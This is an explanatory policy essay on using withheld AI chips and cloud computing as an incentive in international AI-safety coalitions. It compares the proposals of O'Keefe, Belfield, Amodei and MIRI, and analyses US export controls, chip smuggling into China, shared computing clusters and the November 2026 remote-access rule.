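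The biggest difference from a tariff is that refusing to sell AI inputs directly limits the AI development the coalition fears. Even if a refusal to sell chips fails to persuade a country to join, its AI laboratories have less computing power, whereas a failed tariff leaves them working much as before. This benefit to members makes *h* larger in the credibility condition and helps to offset the lost sales. It also gives members a motive to keep a rival outside permanently, which weakens their promise to supply it once it joins.

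The penalties also affect different countries. A tariff hurts any country that exports a lot to the members, while withholding chips mainly hurts countries with AI ambitions. That targeting is useful because a country with no AI industry poses less danger. But such a country could later offer developers a place to work without rules, which Belfield calls a "compute haven", by analogy with a tax haven.

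The climate models assume that damage adds up ton by ton, so a club that covers most of the world achieves most of the benefit. That assumption may not hold for AI. If a single dangerous AI system could cause a catastrophe, a coalition might recruit nearly every state and still fail because of one outsider. Nordhaus left threshold effects like this out of his model and noted that they raise different problems for the design of a coalition.

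### How four AI proposals fill in the model

Several proposals for AI coalitions use this reasoning, though they ask very different things of their members. Cullen O'Keefe's *Chips for Peace* (2024) takes its title from "Atoms for Peace", President Eisenhower's 1953 speech on sharing nuclear technology. Belfield proposes a Secure Chips Agreement to back up a new International AI Agency, much as the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty backs up the International Atomic Energy Agency's inspections. *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), by Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, calls for a coalition led by democracies.

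The Technical Governance Team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) wants states to halt the development of superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses people at every cognitive task, until someone can build it safely. Four members of the team drafted a treaty for this purpose in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025).

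| | What members withhold | From whom | What a state must do to get it |
|---|---|---|---|
| **O'Keefe** | AI chips, data centres and cloud computing, possibly the weights of high-risk models | States that do not comply, including expelled members | Hold frontier AI at home to common safety standards, and help keep high-risk systems from nonmembers |
| **Belfield** | Large quantities of the most advanced AI chips | States that do not meet the new agency's safeguards | Regulate frontier AI to the agency's standards, track its chips and accept monitoring |
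| **Amodei** | Chips and the machines that make them | States outside the coalition, above all adversaries | Meet common standards on AI risks and reject AI-powered repression |
| **MIRI** | AI chips, chipmaking equipment, and use of the members' computing clusters | All states that have not joined | Stop large training runs and related research, put chips in monitored facilities and admit inspectors |

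O'Keefe tries to limit the burden of complying. His safety rules cover only catastrophic risks and would not apply to models without dangerous capabilities. To make membership more rewarding, the countries that profit most from AI would share the benefits with members that would otherwise get little, for example through subsidized access to models, computing capacity, help with adapting models to local needs, or cash. A state that broke the rules could be expelled and lose its access to frontier hardware and software.

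Sharing benefits also carries risks. O'Keefe warns that a state could accept chips or model weights, then leave the agreement and keep them. Renting out computing time avoids this problem. Nordhaus also saw a danger in payments between members and left them out of his model. If three countries agree to split a gain of 300 equally, two of them can propose a new split of 110 each and 80 for the third, and every division is open to a similar counter-offer. O'Keefe would let the receiving countries say which benefits they want, which may make the offer more attractive but gives them more to bargain over.

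Belfield's agreement would build on the chip export controls that the United States and its allies already have, but a state that met the safeguards could buy advanced chips, and one that lost access could regain it by complying again. The founding group could be small, because a handful of countries (the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea) control the crucial steps in the supply chain. The agreement would need these main suppliers as members, whereas Farrokhi and Lashkaripour's club needed countries with large markets.

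Belfield would introduce the scheme in stages. Governments would first give each advanced chip an identity number and record who owns it. They would then make each holder responsible for missing chips and require security features on the chips. The last stage would be to withhold chips from states that reject the safeguards. He expects members to carry out this threat partly for commercial reasons, since a country that regulates its own AI companies would be reluctant to supply chips to a compute haven whose companies can undercut them. He also expects resentment from countries such as Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, which import many chips and, when he wrote, had no effective rules for frontier AI.

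Amodei's coalition would offer chips, and its members would also defend one another against hostile uses of AI, coordinate their safety rules and spread AI's economic benefits, for instance by harmonizing the approval of new drugs. The coalition would start with like-minded democracies and then admit other countries willing to meet its standards, ideally until it included the whole world.

The essay is not entirely clear about which countries would be denied chips. Amodei writes of denying the supply chain to "those outside" the coalition, but also of denying chips to "adversaries". Access to chips would give a neutral country little reason to join if it could still buy them as an outsider. Refusing to sell to any outsider would give more countries a reason to join, but members would lose more sales.

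Adversaries are harder to bring in. A government that uses AI to control its population would have to give up some of its power to join, so its *c* could exceed what chips are worth to it. Amodei accepts that some governments may never join, and wants the coalition to be strong enough to contain and outcompete them. Refusing chips to these governments serves mainly to contain them, and they may dispute the coalition's right to set such terms.

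MIRI asks for much more than the others. Under the draft treaty, members would ban training runs of more than 10<sup>24</sup> calculations, about a twentieth of what Belfield reports for GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023. Runs of between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup> calculations would need approval and monitoring. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be kept in a monitored facility. People could keep using existing models.

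The treaty also restricts research, because better algorithms would weaken its limit on unmonitored chips. Running at full speed, 16 H100s would take about two years to perform 10<sup>24</sup> calculations. But Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the calculations needed for a given result by two thirds each year. After one year of progress at that rate, 16 H100s could produce an equally capable model in eight months, and after two years, in under three months. The members would have to keep lowering the limit or stop the research that improves algorithms.

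Critics object that such a halt would hand the lead to countries that refused to join. MIRI replies that a coalition can work without every country if it includes the United States, China and the main chipmaking countries. Outsiders could not build the most advanced chips, and their existing stocks would wear out and go out of date. Members would also forbid their citizens and companies to fund, teach or otherwise help banned research anywhere, and would ban imports of AI services from nonmembers. The import ban works more like Nordhaus's tariff than a refusal to sell, because it protects members' companies from cheaper competitors.

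MIRI also says that outsiders could weaken the coalition by recruiting its researchers, hosting secret projects for its members or finding algorithms that need fewer chips. The cost of monitoring outsiders falls most heavily on the first states to join. A single outside project that reached superintelligence could also make all the members' sacrifices pointless. The treaty therefore goes beyond incentives to join and would let members attack a prohibited project's computers, or seize or destroy its hardware, if sanctions failed to stop it.

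How strongly such a treaty must reward or penalize governments depends on what they believe about the danger. If a government thinks that its own AI projects could kill its citizens, *g* is larger than *c* and it has reason to stop them even without a reward. Scher and colleagues expect other countries to sign once they understand the risks better, but wrote that the political will did not yet exist. A government that doubts the danger would lose far more than it gained by complying, especially in the United States and China, which would give up the most. These two countries would also be the hardest to penalize. American companies design most AI chips and China is building its own supply, so refusing to sell them chips would put far less pressure on them than on a smaller country. The draft treaty also tries to keep them in by requiring a state that withdraws to first spend 12 months helping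 to neutralize its own large chip clusters, and the remaining members could still act against it if it then raced to build superintelligence.

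## Withholding advanced chips

O'Keefe, Belfield, Amodei and MIRI all treat chips as the main good that members would withhold. No coalition has tried this yet. But the United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, and in January 2025 it published a rule that would have limited chip purchases by most countries. The results give some idea of how long a refusal lasts and what a government can get for lifting it.

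### Why chips are easy to refuse and hard to recover

Chips are rival, and they are easy to withhold because they are physical goods that few companies can make. TSMC makes most of the advanced ones in Taiwan, but the US government can still use the foreign direct product rule to decide who buys them. The rule extends US export law to goods that foreign companies make with American technology, so a chip shipped directly from Taiwan to Malaysia may need a licence from the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). In December 2024, BIS created more rules of this kind to make it harder for certain countries to produce advanced chips themselves, and added controls on high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips need.

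One government can thus bind suppliers in several countries, which spares a coalition a lot of negotiation. But the other members could not keep withholding chips if Washington changed its mind, as it did more than once in 2025. Washington also needs its allies' cooperation. Carnegie Endowment's *The Trump Administration May Be About to Repeal the AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) warns that if Washington restricted chip sales to Japan and the Netherlands, those countries might relax their limits on selling chipmaking equipment to China. Chinese manufacturers could then catch up quickly.

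Once a chip is delivered, the seller has little control over it. US law still applies to it, and reselling it can require another licence, but enforcing this depends on finding the chip. Regulators are also reluctant to shut down a working data centre. In May 2026 BIS confirmed that foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies still needed licences for advanced chips. According to the law firm Crowell & Moring, the same guidance let legitimate data centres keep using and servicing the chips they already had until further notice.

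Once a supplier has delivered a chip, its main leverage over the buyer is that it can refuse to sell more. BIS's November 2026 rule also restricts data centres that rent computing power to Chinese companies, and existing operators could face "future export restrictions" if they continue without a licence. A state that left a coalition after receiving its chips would face the same penalty.

### The AI Diffusion Rule

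The closest thing so far to a chip club was the AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration published in its last days. It divided countries into three groups.

| Group | Members | Access to advanced chips |
|---|---|---|
| **Favoured** | A small set of close US allies | Almost unrestricted |
| **Middle** | Most other countries | About 1,700 H100s per company each year without a licence, and up to 50,000 per country from 2025 to 2027 |
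| **Embargoed** | Countries under US arms embargoes, including China and Russia | None |

The limits counted computing power in H100-equivalents, so a newer chip used up more of the allowance than an older one. A middle-group country could double its allowance of 50,000 H100-equivalents by signing an agreement with the US government. An H100 cost roughly $31,000 in 2025, so the agreement let it buy about $1.6 billion more in chips.

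Cloud companies that met strict security and reporting standards could exceed the national limits if they kept no more than a quarter of their AI chips in the middle group of countries and no more than 7% of their computing power in any one of them. American companies also had to keep most of their chips in the United States. Even approved companies could not build the largest data centres in much of the world.

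A club has to tell outsiders what they must do to get in. According to the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, BIS said the rule was meant to give the most advanced chips and models to companies and destinations "willing to abide by certain safety and security mitigations". Most of the conditions applied to companies, and they were about protecting chips and model weights from theft and diversion. A government could have met all of them without requiring any developer to test a model for dangerous abilities.

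The rule set no published conditions for joining the favoured group, which received the best treatment. The Carnegie Endowment found that the rule provided for agreements to raise a country's limit but did not mention moving up from the middle group, which included Poland, Portugal, Switzerland, Israel and India. So the rule offered states a modest reward for cooperating, while the larger reward of joining the favoured group depended on how close Washington already considered them.

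The Carnegie Endowment recommended telling governments that promotion was possible without specifying the reforms required, to keep some bargaining power. This might suit a country negotiating one deal at a time, but it would probably hurt a coalition, because a government will not pass an unpopular law without knowing whether it will get the chips in return.

India and Israel complained about their exclusion from the favoured group, and companies wanted to sell abroad with fewer restrictions. The ranking also gave the impression that Washington meant to shut out poorer countries permanently. The rules could also be evaded, because each company had its own licence-free allowance. Thirty shell companies could have imported about 51,000 H100s a year without approval.

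In May 2025, the month exporters were due to start complying, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule, so nobody knows whether the limits would have changed any government's policy. The rule formally remained in place for another 18 months, and exporters were unsure which older restrictions still applied. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) rescinded it in November 2026, removing most of its provisions, including the three groups of countries and the controls on model weights. Washington kept the power to create new groups, however, and Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) points out that BIS kept the worldwide reach of the foreign direct product rule for AI chips.

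In the meantime the United States made separate deals. Its agreement with the United Arab Emirates in May 2025 included plans for the country to import 500,000 advanced Nvidia chips a year, ten times what the Diffusion Rule would have allowed a middle-group country over three years. When *Global Compute and National Security* (2025), from the Washington think tank CNAS, described the deal two months later, both sides were still working out the security measures. Other governments could reasonably conclude that money and good relations with the White House would get them chips faster than meeting a published standard. A coalition that later offered chips in return for safety rules would have to compete with deals like this one, which its leading member might still be making.

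### What refusing China costs the seller

The United States has restricted chip sales to China most tightly, but has found it hard to maintain the restrictions. Nvidia designed a slower chip, the H20, to comply with the earlier limits. By the time Washington restricted the H20 too, in April 2025, China had imported almost $18 billion worth (Epoch AI, *Diversion and resale*, 2026). Washington lifted that restriction in July, and in December President Trump said that Nvidia could also sell China the H200, which is about six times as powerful as the H20 but less advanced than Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips. On the same day, the Justice Department announced a case against a US-based operation that had smuggled Nvidia chips to China (The Wire China, 2026).

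The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put the decision into effect on 15 January. Until then, BIS had started from the presumption that it would refuse a licence to sell such chips to China. It now considers applications case by case for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second, if they were already on sale in the United States. The exporter must certify that:

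- total shipments of the chip to China and Macau will not exceed 50% of shipments to customers in the United States;
- the sale will not delay any American order or use factory capacity needed for American customers' chips of similar or better quality;
- the buyer will screen its own customers and block unauthorized remote users;
- an independent American laboratory will test a sample from every shipment before it leaves.

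The volume limit is fairly loose. If Nvidia sold 900,000 H200s in the United States, it could sell 450,000 to China, a third of the combined total.

BIS allows chip exports to China only when the exporter certifies that American buyers do not have to wait. Since no American customer is waiting for these chips, these are likely the sales that would cost Nvidia the most to give up.

These conditions protect only American customers, so a seller could supply a Chinese company before a Japanese or German one without violating them. Coalition members would presumably want to be supplied before outsiders.

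None of the conditions requires anything of the Chinese government. The United States could have offered to lift the restriction in return for safety rules, but it instead relaxed it in return for sales and some control over how the chips are used. China might well have refused to adopt safety rules, but a government that sees a restriction loosened for commercial reasons has less reason to make concessions for the next relaxation.

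Few of the chips seem to have arrived. Grunewald (2026), in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, estimated that only about 40,000 H200s had entered mainland China by November. The Chinese government may be part of the reason, since it had restricted H20 imports after Washington allowed them again in 2025. Washington had banned the H20 that April and released it in July, which gave China good reason to doubt that the supply would last. A buyer with that doubt will not want to build an industry on the chip, so the value of the good, *V*, is lower.

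### How banned chips reach China

The best estimate of chip smuggling into China comes from Epoch AI, which used two methods. It first added up the chips that prosecutors or journalists said had gone missing or been diverted, which came to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, and adjusted the total for false allegations and undetected smuggling. It then separately multiplied the number of dealers in China by the amount each was likely to sell. The first method gave about 530,000 and the second about 700,000. Epoch AI's combined central estimate is 660,000, with a 90% chance that the true number is between 290,000 and 1.6 million.

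The range is wide mainly because nobody knows how much smuggling goes undetected. Epoch AI assumed that about a quarter is detected, partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud. If smugglers are better at hiding than tax evaders, the amount smuggled is higher than estimated. Smuggling appears to have grown from about 159,000 H100-equivalents in 2024 to about 480,000 in 2025, partly because the temporary ban on the H20 made it more profitable.

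The central estimate of smuggled computing power is about a third of all the computing power in China, but only 3% of the world's. It is also about as much as xAI, a leading American AI developer, had at the time. A leak of this size does little harm to a coalition that uses chips to make membership attractive. It is more serious if the coalition fears that a single outside developer could build something catastrophic, because smugglers had already moved enough chips to supply one frontier laboratory.

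The smugglers' methods are not very sophisticated. *Prosecutors Map Nvidia's Smuggling Route to China* (Dennis, 2026) found the same pattern of shell companies and false paperwork in four federal cases. Typically, a little-known company in Southeast Asia orders servers for a data centre and passes them to brokers, who ship them to China. Dealers there can sell them openly because Chinese law does not forbid it. In the largest case, prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of sending $2.5 billion worth of servers to a front company. Grunewald reports that the servers went to a firm in Bangkok and would have needed over 100 megawatts of power, when all of Thailand's data centres together have a few hundred. Anyone who checked whether the buyer had a building to put them in could have reported the order as suspicious.

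Even the manufacturer can have trouble locating chips it has sold. Megaspeed, a Singaporean company, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips between 2023 and November 2025. When Nvidia audited the company at the US government's request, it located about 86,000 of them. Nvidia later said it had identified substantially all the rest, and Megaspeed denies smuggling. Nvidia also said it had stopped supplying Megaspeed in 2025, but *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes later imports that Bloomberg found.

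Smaller shipments are even harder to spot. The research group C4ADS (2026) traced 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China. They were worth $13.4 million in total, an average of about $268,000 each, which is the price of eight or nine H100s.

Smuggled chips can sell in China for one and a half to two times the manufacturer's price, according to Epoch AI. For a buyer with a good broker, the export control therefore works like a tax of 50% to 100%, paid to smugglers. The buyer also gets no warranty and cannot be certain of getting the next batch. Well-funded laboratories can still afford to buy on these terms. Grunewald cites Chinese financing filings in which Moonshot, the developer of Kimi K3.1 Pro, rents banned Nvidia servers from a drone distributor that bought them from a subsidiary of an online liquor seller.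 Moonshot disputes the filings.

In November 2026 BIS responded by requiring licences for advanced chips sent to or resold within Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand. The Commerce Department sees a "higher-than-normal risk" of diversion in these countries (Johnson 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*). Buyers with an American headquarters or parent company are exempt if the exporter reports the sale, so an American cloud company can equip a data centre in Malaysia more easily than a Malaysian company can.

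Basing chip restrictions on smuggling is in one way better for a coalition than the Diffusion Rule, which favoured long-standing allies of the United States. A government can act against smuggling by inspecting data centres and prosecuting front companies, but it can't change its history with the United States. The restrictions will encourage such efforts only if Washington says how much enforcement would be enough to end them. The exemption for American companies also means that a Malaysian firm faces restrictions because of its neighbours' smuggling while its American competitor does not.

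Smugglers can move too. The Carnegie Endowment predicted in 2025 that controls on Southeast Asia would push the trade elsewhere, perhaps to India or Latin America. Brazil is now on the list, but India isn't, even though C4ADS traced some shipments through it. Each country BIS adds makes smuggling more expensive, but also requires honest buyers there to apply for a licence. Beyond some point, a short list of countries that can buy freely would be easier to run than a growing list of restricted ones, and the US would be back to something like the Diffusion Rule.

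### Chinese chips as a substitute

China's main alternative to Nvidia is Huawei's Ascend series. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) judged that even the H200 kept an advantage over Ascend chips in its software and in how well large numbers of chips work together. The second advantage matters most in training, when thousands of chips must constantly exchange results and the slowest connection can delay the rest.

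Output is growing quickly. The semiconductor research firm SemiAnalysis estimated that SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, could process 45,000 advanced wafers a month by the end of 2025, 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. A wafer is the silicon disc that a factory cuts into chips. SemiAnalysis called these estimates conservative and calculated that SMIC could make tens of millions of Ascend processors a year if it used all this capacity for Huawei.

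Huawei's own announcements in September 2026 were less impressive. It will launch its next two AI chips in the first and third quarters of 2027, according to AsiaOne's *China's Huawei sets 2027 launch for new AI chips* (2026). The Taiwanese report SETN's *中國輝達？華為喊AI晶片將提前上市 專家潑冷水* (2026) adds that the first chip will come earlier than planned, but that Huawei has cut the number of chips it will link into one system from 15,488 to 4,096. Experts attributed the cut to shortages of manufacturing capacity and high-bandwidth memory. Huawei's chairman admitted the company could not meet demand inside China, let alone expand abroad in the near future.

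The two accounts are compatible. A processor is of little use for AI without fast memory, so a country can have plenty of processors and still be short of finished chips. For the same reason, the December 2024 controls on memory may have held Huawei back more than any restriction on Nvidia's sales.

China remains far behind in total computing power. Epoch AI's figures imply that it held roughly a tenth of the world's stock at the end of 2025. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* puts China's supply at 2.8 million H100-equivalents (range 1.8 to 4.8 million), including chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. Grunewald thinks that smuggled and rented chips make up almost half of China's total. If so, better enforcement could shrink its supply considerably, at least until Huawei can make up the difference.

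### How long a refusal keeps its value

Those who think the controls work can point to this shortage. After four years of restrictions, Chinese companies pay smugglers up to twice the normal price for chips, and China's leading supplier cannot fill its domestic orders. Companies would have little reason to pay smugglers if Chinese chips were nearly as good or as plentiful as American ones. In 2025, CNAS expected the controls to widen the gap between American and Chinese AI.

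Comparisons of Chinese and American models don't clearly show a widening gap. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, roughly matched OpenAI's o1 a little over four months after o1 appeared. Almost two years later, Raschka estimated Kimi K3.1 Pro's lag at about three months. Such comparisons are rough, and private tests show longer lags. The controls may have kept the gap from closing, or better algorithms and smuggled chips may have made up for what China could not buy. Nobody can observe what Chinese laboratories would have built with unlimited access to Nvidia's best chips.

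Critics of withholding chips argue that it creates the competitor it is meant to hold back. CNAS, which supports controls on China, warns that relying too heavily on export controls encourages other countries to build a supply chain outside American control. The Chinese state has put close to $100 billion into its semiconductor investment fund. Nvidia's lost sales in China also leave customers for Huawei, whose engineers learn from filling the orders. The effect is hard to reverse. When Washington allowed H20 sales again, Beijing restricted them.

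It is unclear how much of this the chip controls caused. The United States was restricting chipmaking equipment as early as 2019, three years before it restricted AI chips, so China already had reason to want its own chip industry. Refusing chips gives Huawei guaranteed customers, but refusing chipmaking equipment and memory limits how many of them it can serve. A coalition that withheld only finished chips would give a rival those customers and leave it free to expand. This is another reason to start with the main suppliers, as Belfield proposed.

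Chips should be a better inducement for countries such as Brazil and Indonesia than for China. These countries have no chip industry comparable to China's, and they can't get large numbers of chips from China as long as Huawei has none to spare. Their best substitute, *S*, is poor, so they should greatly value an offer of reliable supply.

That advantage will probably last into 2027, because Huawei's new chips arrive only during that year and Chinese customers will want them first. After that, it depends largely on memory chips. If Chinese manufacturers learn to make enough of them, the capacity SemiAnalysis describes could turn a shortage into a surplus for export within a few years. Governments on which Washington had imposed a licence requirement instead of offering membership would then have another supplier.

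## Withholding cloud computing

A company that cannot buy advanced chips can often rent them in someone else's data centre. For several years this allowed Chinese laboratories to use Nvidia chips that American law kept out of China. Renting also suits a coalition, because the owner can stop the service if the customer's government breaks the rules.

Rented computing and access to models on their developers' servers are the closest things in AI to Buchanan's swimming pool. Customers can share a data centre, and the owner can charge each of them for what it uses. But once every chip is busy, each new customer makes the others wait. Companies already turn customers away when they run out of capacity. *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 faces GPU crunch amid US-China tech rivalry* (Shen, 2026) reports that Moonshot stopped accepting new subscribers to its Kimi K3 model in July 2026 because it lacked the computing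 power to meet demand.

### How many states can share a cluster

Suppose several states share a cluster of chips that costs $6 million a month. Each state submits an average of one large job a month, at random times, and a job occupies the whole cluster for three days on average. The cluster can therefore finish ten jobs a month. With *N* states, the standard formula for a queue of this kind gives an average wait, in days, of

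$$W=\frac{30}{10-N}-3$$

The states split the cost equally, and each day of waiting costs a state $100,000. The table gives monthly costs in millions of dollars.

| Member states | Average wait | Each state's share of the cluster | Each state's cost of waiting | Total for each state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **4** | 2 days | 1.50 | 0.20 | 1.70 |
| **5** | 3 days | 1.20 | 0.30 | 1.50 |
| **6** | 4.5 days | 1.00 | 0.45 | 1.45 |
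| **7** | 7 days | 0.86 | 0.70 | 1.56 |
| **8** | 12 days | 0.75 | 1.20 | 1.95 |
| **9** | 27 days | 0.67 | 2.70 | 3.37 |

The best size for the coalition is six members. The sixth state pays $1 million and makes the other five wait an extra day and a half each, which costs them $750,000 in total. A seventh would pay about $860,000 but cost the other six $1.5 million. Buchanan's condition, which allows fractions of a member, gives an optimal size of 5.9.

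With six members, the cluster is idle 40% of the time. This spare capacity keeps the queue short when several jobs arrive together, so the members have a reason to refuse a seventh government that asks to use the idle chips.

A pure club would reject the seventh state because admitting it would leave the six members worse off. But they would lose only about $640,000 a month in total after counting its contribution, so a coalition might still admit it if the six value its compliance with the safety rules at more than that.

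The members could also admit the seventh state with a lower priority. Its jobs would run only when nobody else needed the cluster, and would pause whenever a founding member submitted a job. If pausing wastes no work, the founders still wait 4.5 days, while the newcomer waits an average of 22 days, which costs it $2.2 million. If a finished job is worth $3 million to the newcomer and it pays a fee of $500,000, it gains $300,000 a month, and each founder pays about $83,000 less than before. Everyone is better off, but the newcomer would have gained about $1.4 million as an equal member, so protecting the founders this way removes most of its reason to accept the coalition's rules.

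Prices, by contrast, reduce the number of jobs. If a charge for each job led seven states to drop the least valuable seventh of their work, the cluster would receive six jobs a month again and the wait would return to 4.5 days, with seven states sharing the bill. A flat charge favours rich governments, so the coalition could instead give every state the same allowance of cluster time and let states sell what they do not need.

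If a cluster twice as large costs twice as much and runs each job in half the time, the best membership more than doubles, from 6 to 13, and each state's total cost falls from $1.45 million to $1.20 million. This happens because busy and quiet periods even out with more users. States that pool their money in one large cluster can therefore offer membership to more countries than they could with several small ones.

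### Europe's shared supercomputers

The European Union and a group of European states have shared supercomputers since 2018 through the EuroHPC Joint Undertaking. The EU pays up to half the cost of the leading machines, and the country or group of countries that hosts each one pays the rest. LUMI, in Kajaani, Finland, cost about €200 million. The EU paid half, Finland paid about a quarter, and a group of other countries paid the rest.

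The EU's share of time on the machines matches its share of their cost, up to half. Researchers and companies apply for this time through open calls. Publicly funded researchers pay nothing for it, and commercial users can have at most a fifth of it. The countries that paid for the other half of LUMI divide that half of its time according to their contributions.

In 2024 the EU changed the law so that EuroHPC could also run "AI factories", which combine supercomputers designed for AI with technical help, mainly for start-ups and smaller companies. By October 2025 it had chosen 19. A small company could get up to 5,000 chip-hours through a quick application and up to 50,000 through a slightly longer one, while larger requests went through a fuller review. These categories keep small users from waiting behind large ones. Running about 70 chips for a month uses 50,000 chip-hours, so the quick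 routes suit a company adapting an existing model much better than one training a frontier model.

A country outside the EU can take part if it joins the relevant EU funding programme and contributes money, as Britain did in 2024. Companies in countries that have not done this generally cannot apply for the EU's share of computing time. EuroHPC therefore withholds computing time from outsiders, but it does not make a government's access depend on how it regulates dangerous AI.

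Even after expelling a state, a coalition cannot easily cancel that state's claim to a cluster it partly owns. Switzerland lost its full place in EuroHPC in 2021, after wider talks with the EU broke down, but kept its share of the LUMI supercomputer because it had helped to pay for it. If the members want to be able to withdraw computing time from a state that breaks the rules, they should either rent it the time or put the condition in the contract before the state pays.

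### Why renting abroad undid the chip controls

For years US export law treated renting out a chip differently from shipping one. The law firm Wiley (2026), in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, traces the difference to a January 2009 opinion in which BIS concluded that selling computing capacity over a network was not subject to export rules. BIS confirmed this in 2014. At the time this mostly concerned ordinary business computing. After Washington restricted AI chips in 2022, the same reasoning meant that a laboratory in Beijing could lawfully use an Nvidia chip in Malaysia over a network.

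An outsider that could not buy a chip could therefore rent an identical one in another country. The customer had to trust a foreign company with its data and could lose access at short notice, but these drawbacks were far less serious than doing without the chip. Cornelißen (2026), in *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später*, cites a report by The Information that Nvidia chips outside China were decisive in developing Kimi K3.

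Reuters reviewed the internal records of Megaspeed, the Singaporean company that Nvidia audited over missing chips. *Megaspeed's US$13b in AI computing deals* (The Straits Times, 2026) lists some of the agreements. Two entries for March 2025 record refundable deposits of $2.12 billion and $1.52 billion for systems to serve Apex Enterprise Solutions, a Singaporean company that belongs to Alibaba, the Chinese technology group. Some entries overlap, and Reuters could not establish which deals went ahead or who used all the equipment.

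### The US rule of November 2026

The United States tried to close this gap with a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. BIS (2026) describes the rule's purpose as aligning controls on remote access with those on physical shipments. The provision on rented computing is section 744.24 of the export regulations.

The licence requirement covers exporting an advanced chip, re-exporting it or transferring it within a foreign country, but not renting as such. Exporters and others who transfer chips in these ways need a licence if they know that the chip will go into a data centre that provides more than 12,000,000 TPP to companies with headquarters in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. This includes companies based elsewhere whose ultimate parent has its headquarters in one of those places. In US export law, "know" includes being aware of a high probability, and a seller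 cannot avoid the requirement by deliberately ignoring the facts.

According to Nvidia's published speeds, an H100 performs about 989 trillion 16-bit calculations a second, so its TPP is 989 × 16 = 15,824. A B200, from the newer Blackwell generation, performs about 4,500 trillion 8-bit calculations a second, so its TPP is 4,500 × 8 = 36,000.

| Hardware | TPP | Amount that reaches the threshold |
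|---|---|---|
| **H100** | 15,824 | About 760 chips |
| **B200** | 36,000 | About 330 chips |
| **Rack of 72 B200s** | 2,592,000 | Fewer than five racks |

A cluster of 758 H100s is enough for serious work, though it has far fewer chips than frontier training uses. At full speed, it would need about 15 days to perform 10<sup>24</sup> calculations, the most that MIRI's draft treaty would allow in a training run, and about ten months to match the computation used to train GPT-4. The threshold therefore leaves room for companies with ordinary needs, but also for research that MIRI would forbid.

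Morrison Foerster explains several provisions that make the limit harder to avoid:

- **Linked data centres.** BIS adds up the computing power at sites that share work and data over a network as one system. Three linked sites that each provide 300 H100s to Chinese customers exceed the limit together, although none does so alone.
- **Changes of use.** A data centre that bought chips to serve Malaysian companies needs a licence before it switches enough of them to Chinese customers to pass the threshold. This applies even to an owner that had no part in the original export.
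- **Foreign-made equipment.** US export law often exempts foreign products that contain only a small share of American parts. That exemption does not apply here, so a covered chip remains under control inside a server that another country made.

Data centres that provided this much computing to Chinese companies before the rule appeared have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. The threat of losing the ability to buy chips should worry a cloud company that replaces its hardware every few years. A company set up to serve a single Chinese client has less to lose, because it may not plan to buy more chips.

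### Checking who the customer is

Withholding cloud computing depends on finding out who is renting the chips. Johnson quotes the rule as requiring "robust due diligence" on customers, including checks for "any direct or indirect ownership or control" by people in the embargoed countries. A provider can start with the customer's registration papers, directors and bank. It can then trace any corporate shareholders up to a person, a government or a parent company with no owner above it. Company registers in some places do not name the final owners, so the provider may have to rely on documents from the customer it is checking.

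A test based only on the size of a shareholding can fail to show who controls a company. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed that American cloud companies identify anyone who owned at least 25% of a foreign customer or had substantial control over it. Suppose a Chinese group owns 60% of one company, which owns 60% of a second, which owns 60% of the customer. The group can control all three, but its stake in the customer is only 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 21.6%. A provider that looked only for stakes of at least 25% would miss the group. The November rule instead uses the location of the ultimate parent's headquarters.

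BIS applied the same test to chip purchases in May 2026, when it confirmed that the overseas subsidiaries of Chinese companies needed licences. Even then, Trump administration officials disagreed about whether those subsidiaries had ever been allowed to buy chips without one, according to Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026). Given that disagreement, cloud companies can hardly be expected to apply the test consistently.

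Resellers put more companies between the owner of the building and the person using the chips. Megaspeed's 2024 accounts show seven subsidiaries in five overseas markets, according to *Alibaba-Megaspeed financing link traced via Singapore, Malaysia units amid Nvidia chip scrutiny* (Cheong and Liang, 2026). Its records include about $300 million in cloud agreements between its Singaporean and Malaysian units. On paper, each unit could name its sister company as the customer, so finding the final user requires following the contracts to the end.

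A company that supplies only a data centre's building and electricity might not be able to see what its tenant's machines are doing or for whom. The New York Times reported that Speedmatrix, Megaspeed's Malaysian unit, ran Nvidia chips for Alibaba at a data centre belonging to the Malaysian company YTL. Alibaba called the newspaper's reporting "groundless", according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Alibaba, Megaspeed's backer, co-founded a military-linked AI lab*. YTL Power says it complies with Malaysian law and US trade controls, according to SoyaCincau's *YTL Power denies helping China obtain Nvidia GPUs* (2026).

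Much of this business did not need to be secret before November. A provider could look up Apex's ownership link to Alibaba, and on Wiley's reading of the old rules, a data centre could serve Chinese companies. The same customers now have a reason to use another name, so checks that would have identified most Chinese customers in 2025 will probably identify fewer of them in 2027.

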